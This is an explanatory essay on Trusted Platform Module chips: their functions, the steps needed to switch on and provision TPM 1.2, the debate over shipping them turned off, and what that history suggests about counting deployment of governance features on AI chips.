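# Security hardware shipped but left unused: the Trusted Platform Module and what it shows about counting deployment time

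## What a TPM does and when one counts as in use

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or a protected part of a larger processor, that holds cryptographic keys and records what software a computer loads when it starts. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, writes the TPM specifications. PC makers had been fitting TPMs to most business desktops and laptops for about ten years when *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) reported that most owners had never turned theirs on. The same could happen to functions that makers build into AI chips so that governments can check how buyers use them. If it does, when the chips shipped will be a poor guide to how much experience anyone has with those functions.

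The TPM grew out of a weakness in antivirus software. An antivirus program runs in the computer's main memory, where malware with the same privileges can turn it off, so its reports about itself cannot be trusted. By the late 1990s malware had also begun to attack the code that runs before the operating system, which antivirus tools rarely examined. TCG's members wanted to record the state of the software somewhere outside main memory, while adding a dollar or less to the price of a PC. So they designed a passive chip, which responds to commands and never issues any. As Arthur, Challener and Goldman (2015) write in *History of the TPM*, "Just having hardware does nothing". The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), calls the TPM "an observer by design", meaning that some other program has to query it and then act on the answer.

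### Keys, measurements, sealing and attestation

Suppose someone leaves a company laptop on a train with client files on its disk. The Windows password does little to protect those files, because a thief can move the disk to another computer and read it there. Microsoft's *BitLocker overview* gives this attack as one reason for BitLocker, the disk encryption that comes with Windows. Encryption only helps if the thief lacks the key, but the laptop needs that key every time it starts. If the key is stored on the disk, the thief can take it. If software derives the key from a password, the thief can copy the disk and try passwords at leisure.

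A working TPM protects other keys with a storage root key that never leaves the chip. When a program requests a new key, the chip generates one, attaches its own secret value, encrypts the bundle under the storage root key and returns it to the program, which stores it on the ordinary disk. To use the key later, the program sends the bundle back. The chip decrypts it, checks the secret value and any password, and uses the key internally. A thief can copy the bundle, but no other chip can decrypt it. However, Microsoft's *TPM Fundamentals* notes that whoever creates a key can mark it as migratable, which allows it to leave the chip. The TPM also holds an endorsement key, a key pair unique to that chip, whose private half stays inside. The pair identifies the chip much as a serial number would, and a manufacturer's certificate can confirm that it belongs to a genuine TPM.

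The other half of the chip's work is the boot measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of code that comes out differently if anyone alters the code. From power-on, each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before running it. The chip keeps the results in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which software cannot set directly. It can only extend them:

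new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function (SHA-1 in TPM 1.2, which gives 20 bytes) and ‖ joins the two values end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. A malicious boot loader can add measurements, but it cannot erase the one that an earlier program took of it, and to return the register to its good value it would have to find an input that hashes to that value. This protection depends on the first code to run. An attacker who can rewrite that code can make it send the known good hashes and then start anything, so Osborn and Challener want it fully write-protected.

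To seal a secret, a program gives it to the TPM along with a set of register values, and the TPM later releases the secret only if its registers hold those values again. *A Brief Reflection on Trusted Platform Module Support* (Pirker and Haas, 2024) describes how BitLocker uses sealing. One key encrypts the disk, a volume master key protects that key, and a TPM key sealed to the correct boot state encrypts the volume master key. If the laptop starts with its usual firmware and boot loader, the TPM releases the volume master key and the disk can be read. If someone has tampered with the boot loader, the register values differ and the disk stays locked.

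Attestation lets a remote party check a computer's state. Suppose the company wants only unmodified laptops on its network. Its server sends the laptop a new random number each time, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The TPM signs that number together with its register values, using an identity key reserved for this purpose, and the server checks the signature and compares the values with the ones it accepts. The endorsement key cannot do the signing, and TPMs do not ship with an identity key, so someone has to create one when the laptop goes into service. The party that checks the signed values and acts on the result is the verifier. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, splits that job between a verifier, which appraises the evidence, and a "relying party", which decides what to do about it.

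### Versions and forms

The Trusted Computing Group dates the TPM 1.1b specification, the first that manufacturers deployed widely, to February 2002. Version 1.2 came out on 5 November 2003 (Hachman 2003, *Trusted Computing Encryption Chip Updated*) and went into most PCs from 2005. Version 2.0 is a complete redesign, and the revisions in the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* run from March 2013 to March 2026.

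A TPM can be a separate chip on the motherboard or built into a larger chip, such as an Intel or AMD processor or chipset. A separate TPM often has stronger certification against tampering, but its secrets travel over exposed wiring, where an attacker with a probe can read them. A TPM inside the processor is much less exposed to probing but more open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. The NSA declines to say which type is better.

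### The five stages

A machine with a TPM chip on its motherboard must go through several steps before its disk is unreadable to a thief, and it can stop at any of them.

| Stage | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Present | The hardware is in the machine, whatever its state. |
| Switched on | The TPM is on. Version 1.2 has two separate switches, "enabled" and "activated", and both must be on. |
| Provisioned | The TPM is switched on, has an owner, and has the keys and certificates that software needs. |
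| In use | Some software calls on it in normal operation. |
| Relied on | Someone makes a decision, such as releasing a key or granting access, that depends on its answer. |

A TPM has an owner once somebody has set an owner secret in the chip. That step also creates the storage root key.

If the laptop on the train has a TPM that is turned off, its user may not know that the chip exists. Microsoft, in *What's a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?*, tells people who find no "Security processor" entry in their Windows settings that they might have a TPM that is turned off. BitLocker can still encrypt the disk, but the user gets only the protection available on a laptop with no TPM. They have to type a password at each start or plug in a USB stick that carries a startup key. Microsoft disables the password option by default because nothing limits the number of guesses, and the USB stick doesn't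 protect the disk if a thief finds it in the same bag as the laptop.

Microsoft says that applications cannot use a version 1.2 TPM until it is enabled, activated and owned. These three settings give eight possible operating modes. A TPM that is turned on but has no owner has no storage root key and cannot create or load keys. BitLocker therefore cannot use it to seal its own key, and the chip adds no protection against a thief. The firmware can already send measurements to the TPM at every start, and the registers then hold an accurate record of the boot, but no program can yet use that record to protect anything.

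A provisioned TPM is ready for use, and Windows provisions version 2.0 chips by default. Provisioning does not encrypt anything, so if the user never turns on BitLocker, the files stay in plain text. Microsoft also describes a case in which the disk is encrypted but the data is unprotected. On laptops that qualify, Windows starts encrypting the disk as soon as the initial set-up ends, but with a "clear key" that leaves the data readable. Windows removes this key only after it has backed up a recovery key and tied the disk to the TPM, which requires an administrator to sign in with a Microsoft account or the laptop to join an organisation's directory. On a laptop with only local accounts, the clear key is never removed, so a thief can read the files even if the TPM is working properly.

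Provisioning can also be undone. Early PC makers shipped the certificate for the endorsement key on the hard disk, and IT departments, which often erase new machines to install their own software, deleted it. Arthur and colleagues recount that version 1.2 added about two kilobytes of permanent memory inside the chip to store the certificate more safely.

The difference between "in use" and "relied on" is the easiest one to miss. Some monitoring programs read a laptop's boot measurements only to watch for changes, while others also judge whether the machine is trustworthy. If the company installs a program that logs these measurements every morning, the TPM is in use by any fair definition. But if nobody reads the log and the disk key does not depend on the chip, the thief still gets the files. The company might learn from the log afterwards that someone had altered the laptop's start-up code.

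Once BitLocker has sealed its key to the TPM, the disk unlocks automatically only if the TPM releases the key. A thief who moves the disk to another computer gets scrambled data, because the chip is still in the laptop. A thief who alters the boot loader is asked for the recovery password. A thief might instead leave the firmware alone, swap in a disk with a different operating system, and request the key from the TPM there. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* explains why this fails. Windows seals the key to a value of 0 in register 11, and the boot manager changes that register to 1 before it passes control to any boot loader. The register doesn't return to 0 until the next restart, so the thief's system can't get the key.

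The thief can still start the laptop normally. The TPM then releases the key without requiring any input, and the thief reaches the Windows sign-in screen with the key already in memory. This protects well against a casual thief but less well against a skilled one. TCG never intended the TPM to be proof against physical attack, and Pirker and Haas describe two cases, from 2019 and 2021, in which attackers tapped the wiring between a separate TPM and the rest of a laptop and got past the disk encryption. Requiring a PIN helps because the TPM then releases the key only after someone enters the PIN. Under the settings that Windows 8 applied to version 2.0 chips, a thief gets 32 wrong guesses at once and then one every two hours, or roughly 4,400 in a year. Microsoft recommends a PIN against skilled attackers who have plenty of time with the machine, and considers the TPM alone enough against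 opportunistic thieves.

Deployment stages apply to each function of a TPM separately. A laptop can rely on its TPM for disk encryption while attestation is dormant, meaning present but not in use. Attestation has further to go because a verifier has to know which register values are good, and in 2024 the NSA found that few vendors published them. It also found no product that combined device identities, signed reports and known good values to decide which machines to admit to a network. Purchasing rules may not help either. The NSA says the US Defense Department requires organisations only to buy TPMs, though the department's separate configuration rules do require certain uses, such as protecting login credentials. The activation gap is the difference, across a population of machines on a given date, between the number in which a feature is present and the number in which it is in use.

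### The same stages on an AI chip

A governance feature on an AI chip is meant to help a government, a treaty partner or the chip's maker check or limit how somebody uses the chip. A signed report of the chip's identity and firmware would be one example. This is attestation, as on a laptop with a TPM, but in a data centre. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an exported chip still runs approved firmware. The circuit has to be in the chip and switched on, and the chip needs keys and certificates that the regulator accepts. A program has to request the report routinely, and someone has to act when a report is bad or fails to arrive. If any of these is missing, the regulator has no check on the chip, even though the feature shipped in every unit. The comparison with the TPM fits least well for a feature that enforces a limit by itself, such as one that stops the chip from running without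 a valid licence. Such a feature works without a program querying it, so once it is switched on and has its keys, it would become "in use" and "relied on" at the same time.

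## The steps needed to switch on a TPM 1.2 chip

Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, a TPM 1.2 chip left the factory with everything off, and someone normally had to be at the PC to switch it on. This was a minor chore for one laptop, but a company with thousands of them needed staff and a budget for it.

### Eight modes

A TPM 1.2 chip is enabled or disabled, active or inactive (also called "deactivated"), and owned or unowned. These three settings combine into eight modes, which the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles* (2003) numbers S1 to S8. In S1 every function works, in S5 the chip is on but has no owner, and in S8 everything is off except the commands that change the mode.

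| Enabled | Active | Owned | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Everything (S1). |
| Yes | Yes | No | A limited set of commands, including the one that sets an owner (S5). There is no storage root key yet, so programs cannot seal data. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hashing and boot measurements, but no use of keys. A person has to activate the chip and restart the PC. |
| Yes | No | No | Hashing and boot measurements. A program can set an owner, but the chip stays unusable until someone activates it. |
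| No | Yes | Yes | Hashing and boot measurements. The chip keeps its keys, and the owner can enable it again from software. |
| No | Yes | No | Hashing and boot measurements. A person has to enable the chip before it can have an owner. |
| No | No | Yes | Hashing and boot measurements. The owner can enable the chip from software, but activating it takes a person and a restart. |
| No | No | No | Hashing, boot measurements and the commands that change the mode (S8). |

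Hashing and boot measurements appear in the six rows where the chip is disabled or inactive. Microsoft lists both among the few things a disabled chip can still do, and describes the deactivated state as similar.

### Why there are two off switches

A chip that is disabled or inactive cannot load keys or seal data. The two settings differ, though, in who can change them and in what else a change requires.

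Once a chip has an owner, the owner can disable and re-enable it with a software command, TPM_OwnerSetDisable. The command requires only the owner secret and works over a network. Disabling the chip leaves its keys intact. Activating a chip always requires a person at the machine, followed by a restart. The Trusted Computing Group saw no need for an owner's version of the activation command, because an owner who wants the chip off can disable it.

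The restart is necessary because the chip stores the active setting both as a permanent flag and as a working copy. Only the working copy determines whether a command runs, and the chip refreshes it from the permanent flag each time the PC starts, so a change to the permanent flag has no effect until the next start. This arrangement was meant as a convenience for users. Someone who does not want a laptop to reveal its identity during a session can send TPM_SetTempDeactivated, which changes only the working copy, and the chip is active again after a restart.

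When setting up a new PC, the important difference between a deactivated chip and a disabled one is that the deactivated chip can still get an owner. The 2003 specification contradicts itself on this. According to one passage, TPM_TakeOwnership, the command that sets an owner, works on a deactivated chip, but a passage shortly afterwards rules that out. Later documents favour the first passage. The Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific Trusted Platform Module* (2008), a set of requirements for security evaluations of the chips, bars a disabled chip from getting an owner but has no such rule for an inactive one. Microsoft states explicitly that a chip can get an owner while it is enabled and deactivated.

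Setup can therefore stop with the chip enabled and owned but inactive. Such a chip has a storage root key and an owner password, but BitLocker still cannot use it. A count of working chips that includes every owned chip would be too high.

### Off by default

In its 2003 specification, the Trusted Computing Group recommends S8 as the default delivery state, with the stated purpose of giving the customer the most control. Moving a chip from S8 to S1 requires physical access to the PC. The recommendation is a "should" in an explanatory comment, so a PC maker could deliver a machine with its chip switched on if a customer asked for that. Under a separate, binding rule, every chip "MUST ship with no Owner installed", so a chip maker could not deliver a chip in S1, which requires an owner.

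Later documents kept the chip off by default after the 2003 text. The 2008 protection profile requires a chip to be "disabled, inactive and unowned when created", which is firmer than the earlier "should". That rule applies to the chip as it leaves the chip maker, so PC makers could have set the machines they sold differently. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009), which is based on revision 103 of the specification, keeps the separate sections on enabling, activating and taking ownership. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 1.2 Main Specification* page lists revision 116 as the latest version. The command reference for that revision, *TPM Main Part 3 Commands* (2011), still requires a person at the machine to enable or activate a chip that has no owner.

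### Proving that a person is there

Certain TPM 1.2 commands fail unless a flag called physical presence is set to indicate that someone is at the computer. A PC maker can wire a pin on the chip to a switch that sets the flag when pressed. Alternatively, the BIOS, the firmware that runs before the operating system, can set the flag with a command during start-up, typically after somebody presses a key. The Trusted Computing Group considered early start-up safe for this because nobody can interfere with the software running then without physical access. The BIOS can then lock the flag until the next start, so that malware in Windows cannot set it.

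These are the main commands for setting up a chip and for resetting it.

| Command | Effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| TPM_PhysicalEnable | Enables the chip. | A person at the machine. |
| TPM_PhysicalSetDeactivated | Sets the permanent active or inactive flag. | A person at the machine, a chip that is already enabled, and a restart before the change takes effect. |
| TPM_SetOwnerInstall | Allows or blocks the setting of an owner. | A person at the machine and an enabled chip with no owner. |
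| TPM_TakeOwnership | Sets the owner secret and creates the storage root key. | An enabled chip with no owner, an endorsement key, and an ownership flag that allows it. |
| TPM_ForceClear | Removes the owner and the storage root key. | A person at the machine, during start-up. |

Of these steps, only TPM_TakeOwnership works without a person at the machine. The others require someone to be present, which blocks malware but also administrators' scripts. Microsoft warns that scripts typically cannot perform those other steps unless the PC maker supplies a tool.

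### One laptop from start to finish

To let BitLocker use the TPM in a new laptop, a technician restarts the laptop, presses the key that opens the BIOS settings, and looks for the chip's setting. *TPM Provisioning*, Segall's training course on preparing these chips for use, says that each BIOS puts the setting in a different place. Common headings are "Security", "TPM Security" and "Security Chip". Some BIOSes enable and activate the chip with a single option, while others have separate options that the technician must find and change.

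When the technician chooses "enable", the BIOS sends TPM_PhysicalEnable, and the chip sets its permanent disable flag to false. For "activate", the BIOS sends TPM_PhysicalSetDeactivated with the value false. Enabling must come first because the chip does not accept the activation command while it is disabled. The laptop then restarts so the new setting takes effect. Segall notes that a few systems need several restarts.

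The technician could also begin in Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Trusted Platform Module Management Step-by-Step Guide* describes the steps in Windows Vista. An administrator opens the TPM console, clicks "Initialize TPM" and restarts the PC. Before Windows loads, the BIOS shows a prompt, and someone at the keyboard has to accept the change. The administrator then logs in again, but Vista blocks the setup wizard from restarting by itself, so the administrator has to right-click the Windows Defender icon, open a menu of blocked programs and select the wizard. By Windows 8 the wizard reopened on its own, and later changes to Windows and the TPM removed most of the other steps.

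The laptop's chip is now in S5 and ready for an owner. The setup software picks an owner secret and a second secret for the storage root key, each 20 bytes. It encrypts both with the public half of the chip's endorsement key and sends them with TPM_TakeOwnership. The chip first checks that it has no owner, that its ownership flag allows one, and that it has an endorsement key. It then decrypts the secrets, generates a storage root key of at least 2,048 bits, and creates a random value that will tie later encrypted data to this chip. Its reply includes a code computed from the owner secret, which the software uses to confirm that the chip received the right secret. If the ownership flag is set to block new owners, the command fails, and someone has to go back to the machine and run TPM_SetOwnerInstall.

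The endorsement key could also be missing, in which case the technician had to create one before taking ownership. Ng (2008), in *TPM Fundamental*, a tutorial from the chip maker Infineon, says that the manufacturer typically generates the key in the factory and backs it with a certificate. But Segall found that, across the industry, many manufacturers supplied no endorsement key and most of those that did supplied no certificate, so the memory that version 1.2 had added to hold the certificate was often empty. The two accounts are compatible if Ng was describing Infineon's own practice.

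A missing certificate matters little for disk encryption but a great deal for attestation. The company can certify the key itself, but its technician should copy the public half before taking ownership, because TPM_TakeOwnership turns off open access to it. Segall warns that reading it afterwards is much more complicated.

The last step is to store the owner password. Windows can generate one and save it in a file named after the computer, and Microsoft recommends keeping that file on removable storage and a printed copy in a safe place. This is reasonable for one laptop, but a company with 10,000 would have to keep a file and a printout for each. It would probably prefer to store the passwords centrally in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users and computers. According to Microsoft's *Initialize and Configure Ownership of the TPM*, if company policy requires this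 central backup, Windows cannot finish the setup while the PC is disconnected from the company's network, even if the user has pressed the key at start-up.

### Ten thousand laptops

The Trusted Computing Group planned for large fleets in its 2003 specification, which gives the example of a corporate IT department that wants to take control of the chips remotely. The PC maker delivers the machines in state S5 (enabled and active but unowned). When a new PC connects to the company network, the IT department runs TPM_TakeOwnership without visiting the machine. An eavesdropper on the network learns nothing useful, because only the chip can decrypt the owner secret.

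S5 has a weakness that S8 lacks. The 2008 protection profile lets any user take ownership of an enabled, unowned chip if the ownership flag allows it. Malware that reaches a new laptop before the IT department does could set its own owner secret, and someone would then have to clear the chip in person. Segall also warns that a script running under ordinary Windows might be communicating with malware that imitates a TPM. Segall considers this unlikely but catastrophic, because everything the company later believes about that machine would rest on a false key. Starting each PC from a trusted disc with no network access is safer, but it again requires a technician at every machine, which Segall describes as costly and hard to scale.

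A rough calculation with assumed figures illustrates how much the delivery state matters. If 10,000 PCs arrive in S8 and a technician needs 10 minutes at each, including the walk between desks, the job takes about 1,667 hours. For PCs delivered in S5, suppose the IT department spends 16 hours writing and testing a script, which fails on 2% of the machines. If each failure needs a 10-minute visit, the visits take about 33 hours and the whole job about 49.

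| Delivery state and method | Assumed effort | Staff hours | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| S8, while IT prepares the new PC | 3 extra minutes per PC | 500 | 63 |
| S8, at the user's desk | 10 minutes per PC | 1,667 | 208 |
| S8, across scattered offices | 20 minutes per PC | 3,333 | 417 |
| S5, remote script | 16 hours, plus 10-minute visits to 2% of PCs | 49 | 6 |

On these assumptions, S8 delivery takes about 34 times as much work as S5 when technicians go from desk to desk. The ratio depends heavily on how often the script fails. If it failed on 20% of the machines, S5 would take about 349 hours, a fifth of the time for S8.

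S8 chips take the least work to switch on before the PCs reach their users. Segall recommends doing it then because the IT department is already installing software. However, this doesn't help with PCs already in use. If the company replaces a quarter of its fleet each year, preparing the 2,500 new PCs takes 125 hours a year, and the last old PC leaves after four years. Even if the company decided on the first day to use its TPMs and followed this plan without a mistake, half its PCs would still be unprepared after two years.

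A company also had to request S5 in advance to get the saving. Suppose it accepted S8 machines because it had no plans for the TPM, then decided two years later to encrypt its disks. It had to send people to the desks, and each visit interrupted somebody's work.

### How the process failed

Microsoft described TPM setup as usually straightforward, which was fair for a single PC with a suitable BIOS. Setup was harder for a company that bought from several PC makers. It could not give its technicians one set of instructions, because the menus, the wording of the prompts and even the keys to press varied by manufacturer. If the Vista wizard found a BIOS that did not meet Microsoft's requirements, it stopped and referred the administrator to the PC maker's documentation.

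A BIOS setting could hide the chip from Windows. A third-party driver could also prevent Microsoft's own driver from loading, in which case BitLocker reported that the PC had no TPM. An administrator who surveyed the fleet from inside Windows would have wrongly recorded those machines as having no chip. Taking ownership could also cause problems. Segall mentions reports that the Windows 7 setup tool left the TPM in a state where only BitLocker could use it.

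The Trusted Computing Group required that the chip have no way to recover a lost owner password. A company that used the chips only for disk encryption could lose its passwords and not notice for years, because BitLocker does not need them to unlock a disk at start-up. But the owner has to authorise each new identity key, and attestation depends on those keys. If the company later wanted its servers to check its laptops through attestation, it would have had to clear every chip and start again.

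Clearing removes the owner secret, the storage root key and the random value that ties encrypted data to the chip, but leaves the endorsement key. The files that hold the other keys are still on the disk, but no chip can decrypt them, so any data protected only by those keys is lost. Microsoft therefore tells administrators to have a backup or a recovery method before clearing. Clearing through Windows 8 also turned the chip off, and Segall found that some BIOSes did the same. The technician then had to enable, activate and take ownership of the chip again, and also recover the disk.

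Anyone at the machine could easily clear a chip without the owner password. TPM_ForceClear is meant for owners who have forgotten the password, so it cannot require it. Ng notes that the command works only during start-up, which protects the chip from malware in Windows but not from a person at the keyboard. Some BIOSes offered "Clear" as a menu option, and Segall advises setting a BIOS password to reduce the risk that someone selects it by accident. Without a BIOS password, a technician checking whether the chip was on could erase its keys by choosing the wrong option in an unfamiliar menu.

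## Why the chips were delivered switched off

The Trusted Computing Group recommended delivering TPMs in state S8, knowing that they would do almost nothing until somebody turned them on. The recommendation was meant to protect privacy, keep owners in control of their machines and stop malware from taking over new chips. The malware argument was about engineering, while the other two came out of a public dispute in which many people expected software companies to use the chip against the people who bought it.

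### The quarrel over trusted computing

In 1999 Intel put a serial number that software could read into its Pentium III processors. The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's independent advisory body on data protection, wrote in its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004) that such schemes "faced setbacks because of the risks to privacy". The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), described the serial number as a first step in an Intel plan to build TPM-like functions into the processor. In his account, the hostile reaction seems to have led Intel to pause and set up the consortium that became the Trusted Computing Group.

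The controversy grew in June 2002, when Microsoft unveiled a plan called Palladium. A small protected system would run beside Windows, shield chosen programs from everything else on the PC, and use a security chip to prove to outsiders which programs were running. Microsoft meant to leave it off by default. But the project had begun in 1997 as a way to protect films and music from copying, and critics assumed that was still its purpose. Microsoft shipped only one part of the design, BitLocker, in Windows Vista.

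Anderson's main complaint was that the technology gave companies power over a PC's owner. A film company's server could ask a PC for an attestation and send the film only to a player program that enforced the company's rules. If the owner modified the player, it would fail the check. Anderson expected software companies to use the same method to keep customers from leaving. A law firm holding protected documents from a thousand clients would need each client's permission to move the files to a rival word processor. Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, called the technology "treacherous computing" because it secures a computer against its owner as well as for them.

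Safford, an IBM researcher who had a working chip, thought much of this was invention. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), which uses the consortium's earlier name, he replied that the critics had lumped together the chip, Palladium and copy protection. The chip only answers requests, and its specifications contain no list of approved hardware and no blacklist of serial numbers. Safford was right about the chip as it stood, and Anderson called the current version passive in his revised text of August 2003. But Anderson was mostly worried about what companies would build on top of it, and Safford conceded that trusted computing could strengthen "good applications or bad".

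### Privacy

Safford agreed that the endorsement key identifies the machine. The public half of the key is a random number and, as the Trusted Computing Group said in its 2003 specification, becomes personal data only when someone links it to a person. But linking is easy. If a laptop showed the same key to a bookshop, a clinic and a newspaper, the three could match their records and connect them to the name and address the bookshop would have.

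The TPM's designers therefore had the chip sign attestations with separate identity keys, so that the laptop could use a different one for each site. Somebody still had to vouch that an identity key belonged to a genuine TPM. At first a third party, called a Privacy Certification Authority, did this. It saw the endorsement key, so it could tell which identities belonged to the same machine. Version 1.2 added Direct Anonymous Attestation, which proves cryptographically that an identity key comes from a genuine chip without revealing the endorsement key. The Article 29 Working Party welcomed this but pointed out that each application would choose between the two methods. A shop could therefore insist on the older one.

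The privacy concern was well founded for attestation, but sealing a laptop's disk key to its own TPM sends nothing to anyone. Even with the chip on, attestation required the owner to authorise each new identity key. For an owner who never created one, turning off the whole chip added little privacy and stopped it from protecting the disk key.

The Article 29 Working Party had a good argument for cautious defaults. It doubted that the average user could understand a TPM well enough to make an informed choice, and it wanted protection that did not depend "on steps that the user has to take". This argument supports leaving attestation off, but it equally supports turning disk encryption on, because people who never open the settings also need their data protected if they lose a laptop.

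### The owner's control

In June 2004 an Intel engineer briefed a US government advisory board on the consortium's policies. The briefing, *TCG Update for ISPAB* (Wiseman, 2004), listed a commitment to keep owners and users "in full control" of their computers and to require owners to opt in. A chip delivered switched off lets its owner decide whether to use it.

Letting owners decide whether to turn the chip on gave individuals less control than it seemed to. In an office the owner is the employer, and the Article 29 Working Party concluded that companies in the consortium could not claim that individuals had a free choice. Home users did have a choice in 2004, but the Working Party wondered how long it would last if the TPM became "a necessary feature to participate in the information society". The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold, in *Article 29 Working Party Report* (2004), referred more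 bluntly to "the opt-in myth of trusted computing". Anderson explained that owners could always turn the chip off, but then it would not release the keys to their files or their bank account. He thought the consequences of turning it off might be intolerable by 2008.

That did not happen, perhaps partly because the chips were delivered switched off. A bank that demanded attestation in 2008 would have turned away nearly all its customers, because so few had a working TPM. *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (Schoen, 2004), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had similarly argued that TPMs were still too rare to threaten consumers, so there was time to change the design. If this is right, opt-in protected home users mainly as a group, by keeping working chips too rare for anyone to exploit. It would have discouraged useful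 software for the same reason. It is hard to say how much opt-in contributed, since Microsoft had also dropped most of Palladium.

Critics wanted an alternative to the off switch. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, a response to Intel's policy for a related technology called LaGrande, warned that trusted computing could reduce owners' control "even when deployed on an opt-in basis". One alternative, described in Linux Journal's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, was an "owner override", which would let an owner at the keyboard make the chip sign an attestation with register values the owner had chosen. A company could still detect software changes on its own laptops, but a film company could no longer trust a customer's PC. Members of the Trusted Computing Group refused because the override would have removed the main benefit of attestation for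 anyone who did not already trust the owner.

### Malware

Ke, of Microsoft's BitLocker team, gave a simpler reason in *Is anyone out there?*, a blog post from the Vista years, saying that PC makers should ship TPMs switched off so that malware cannot take control of them. The advice follows a principle in the Trusted Computing Group's 2003 specification that no remote party should be able to change a chip's status unless the owner knows about it or someone is at the machine.

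Malware could have claimed a chip delivered switched on (S5), but the damage would usually have been modest. A new chip protects no data yet, so there would have been nothing to steal from it. The malware would have gained the power to disable the chip and to authorise identity keys. The company would probably have found out when its own attempt to take ownership failed. Delivering chips switched off (S8) already meant a visit to every PC, so it saved work only if malware would otherwise have claimed the chips in most of the company's PCs before the IT department did.

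Home users were more exposed, since many would never try to take ownership of the chip and so wouldn't notice an intruder. But they would have had nothing in the chip to lose until they turned on a program such as BitLocker.

### The 2005 guidance

The Trusted Computing Group restated opt-in for a wider audience in 2005, in *Design, Implementation, and Usage Principles*, first published in May, with version 2.0 following in December. The May text, quoted in detail by Stanford's internet law centre (Stanford CIS, 2005), contains the sentence "TPM is opt-in" and calls for "positive assent" from the platform owner. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the guidance was also meant to promote ease of use. The May text acknowledges that ease of use conflicts with fine-grained control but does not resolve the conflict.

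The phrase "positive assent" left PC makers to decide what counted as assent. One maker could deliver the chip on but unowned and reasonably say that it had followed the guidance, because setting an owner secret is a deliberate act. Another could turn everything off and put the setting deep in a BIOS menu. The consortium could not enforce one reading because the principles were, as Stanford CIS noted, "guidance rather than ... legally binding terms of use". It admitted that it could do little about a manufacturer determined to subvert them.

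Schoen had already criticised a draft for this, and for a loophole in its condemnation of companies that forced customers to use the TPM. The draft allowed companies to do so if their business needed it, and suggested that a bank without remote attestation "might not stay solvent for long". Schoen replied that banks were managing without it.

PC makers interpreted opt-in differently. Several major ones delivered machines with the TPM off, and others left it in states that varied by maker and even across one maker's product lines. Large customers could order PCs with the TPM already on, as Ke advised companies with a controlled set-up process to do, but a small firm buying ten laptops from a shop could not.

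### The NSA's case for switching on

The account of the inconsistent states comes from an NSA white paper, *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*, which the Trusted Computing Group hosts on its website. The paper is undated but cites a specification from February 2011. The NSA argues that opt-in had "inadvertently hindered" large organisations from using the more than 400 million TPMs shipped by then, and that developers had held back because they could not predict what state a chip would be in. The agency wanted PC makers to be free to deliver TPMs that did not need anyone at the keyboard, in a configuration software could rely on, and it endorsed a new firmware interface for this.

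The point about developers is persuasive, although the paper offers no survey of them and names no PC makers. A program that needs a TPM must also handle a chip that is off, or on but inactive, or owned by somebody who has forgotten the password. Each case requires more code and leads to more calls to the help desk. Uniformity alone would not have helped, because if every maker had followed the S8 recommendation exactly, developers would have found the chip in the same unusable state on every PC.

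The NSA also argued that some makers had interpreted "user" too narrowly. It read the December guidance as allowing the word to cover PC makers and service providers as well as administrators and the person at the keyboard. A PC maker is responsible for the integrity of its firmware, so it could count as a user of the TPM and turn the chip on for that purpose.

This is the weakest part of the paper. The May version of the guidance, as Stanford CIS quotes it, asks for the consent of the "platform owner" and defines the owner as the party whose policy the system carries out. For a purchased PC, that is the buyer. If the manufacturer can opt in on the buyer's behalf, the buyer has very little choice.

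On privacy, the NSA says that the consortium had worked with privacy advocates and mitigated several of their concerns. The Article 29 Working Party would have agreed in part, since the consortium had adopted several of its suggestions in version 1.2. The NSA was writing about large organisations, where the Working Party also thought the technology could improve security. The Working Party's doubts were mostly about consumers, for whom it found the benefit less clear. But the early TPMs went mainly into business machines. Wiseman's list of PCs shipping with them in June 2004 includes IBM ThinkPads and NetVista desktops and HP's D530 desktops. The disadvantages of shipping TPMs switched off therefore fell largely on companies, while many of the consumers this was supposed to protect had no TPM at all. Employees did have TPMs in their work machines, but opt-in let their employers decide whether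 to switch them on.

### Germany, China and Russia

The German government took the opposite view from the NSA. Its *Federal Government White Paper on Trusted Computing and Secure Boot* (2012) states that trusted computing systems "must be deactivated" on delivery and that owners must be able to turn them off again later. The paper is dated August 2012, and the interior ministry released it that November, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2012).

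Germany supported the TPM for industry, government and private users, and wanted public agencies to benefit from cheap mass-market chips. But it was concerned about sovereignty, because a ministry whose PCs depended on keys or permissions from a foreign company might lose the use of those PCs in a crisis. The paper therefore rules out giving any outside party even partial control over a government machine. It also allows an owner to hand control to the manufacturer only with "conscious and informed consent". That condition is hard to reconcile with the NSA's idea of the PC maker as a user who can turn on the chip.

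The German paper requires that turning the chip off not impair software that makes no use of trusted computing. The requirement doesn't cover software that does use trusted computing, which may still stop working. This was the strongest part of Anderson's objection, because he expected companies to rely on it to make turning the chip off impractical.

The government had little leverage over PC makers and acknowledged that a country acting alone had little chance of success. In July 2013 the FSFE's German coordinator wrote to the consumer protection minister about the paper, and Kirschner (2013) reported that manufacturers had not yet reacted.

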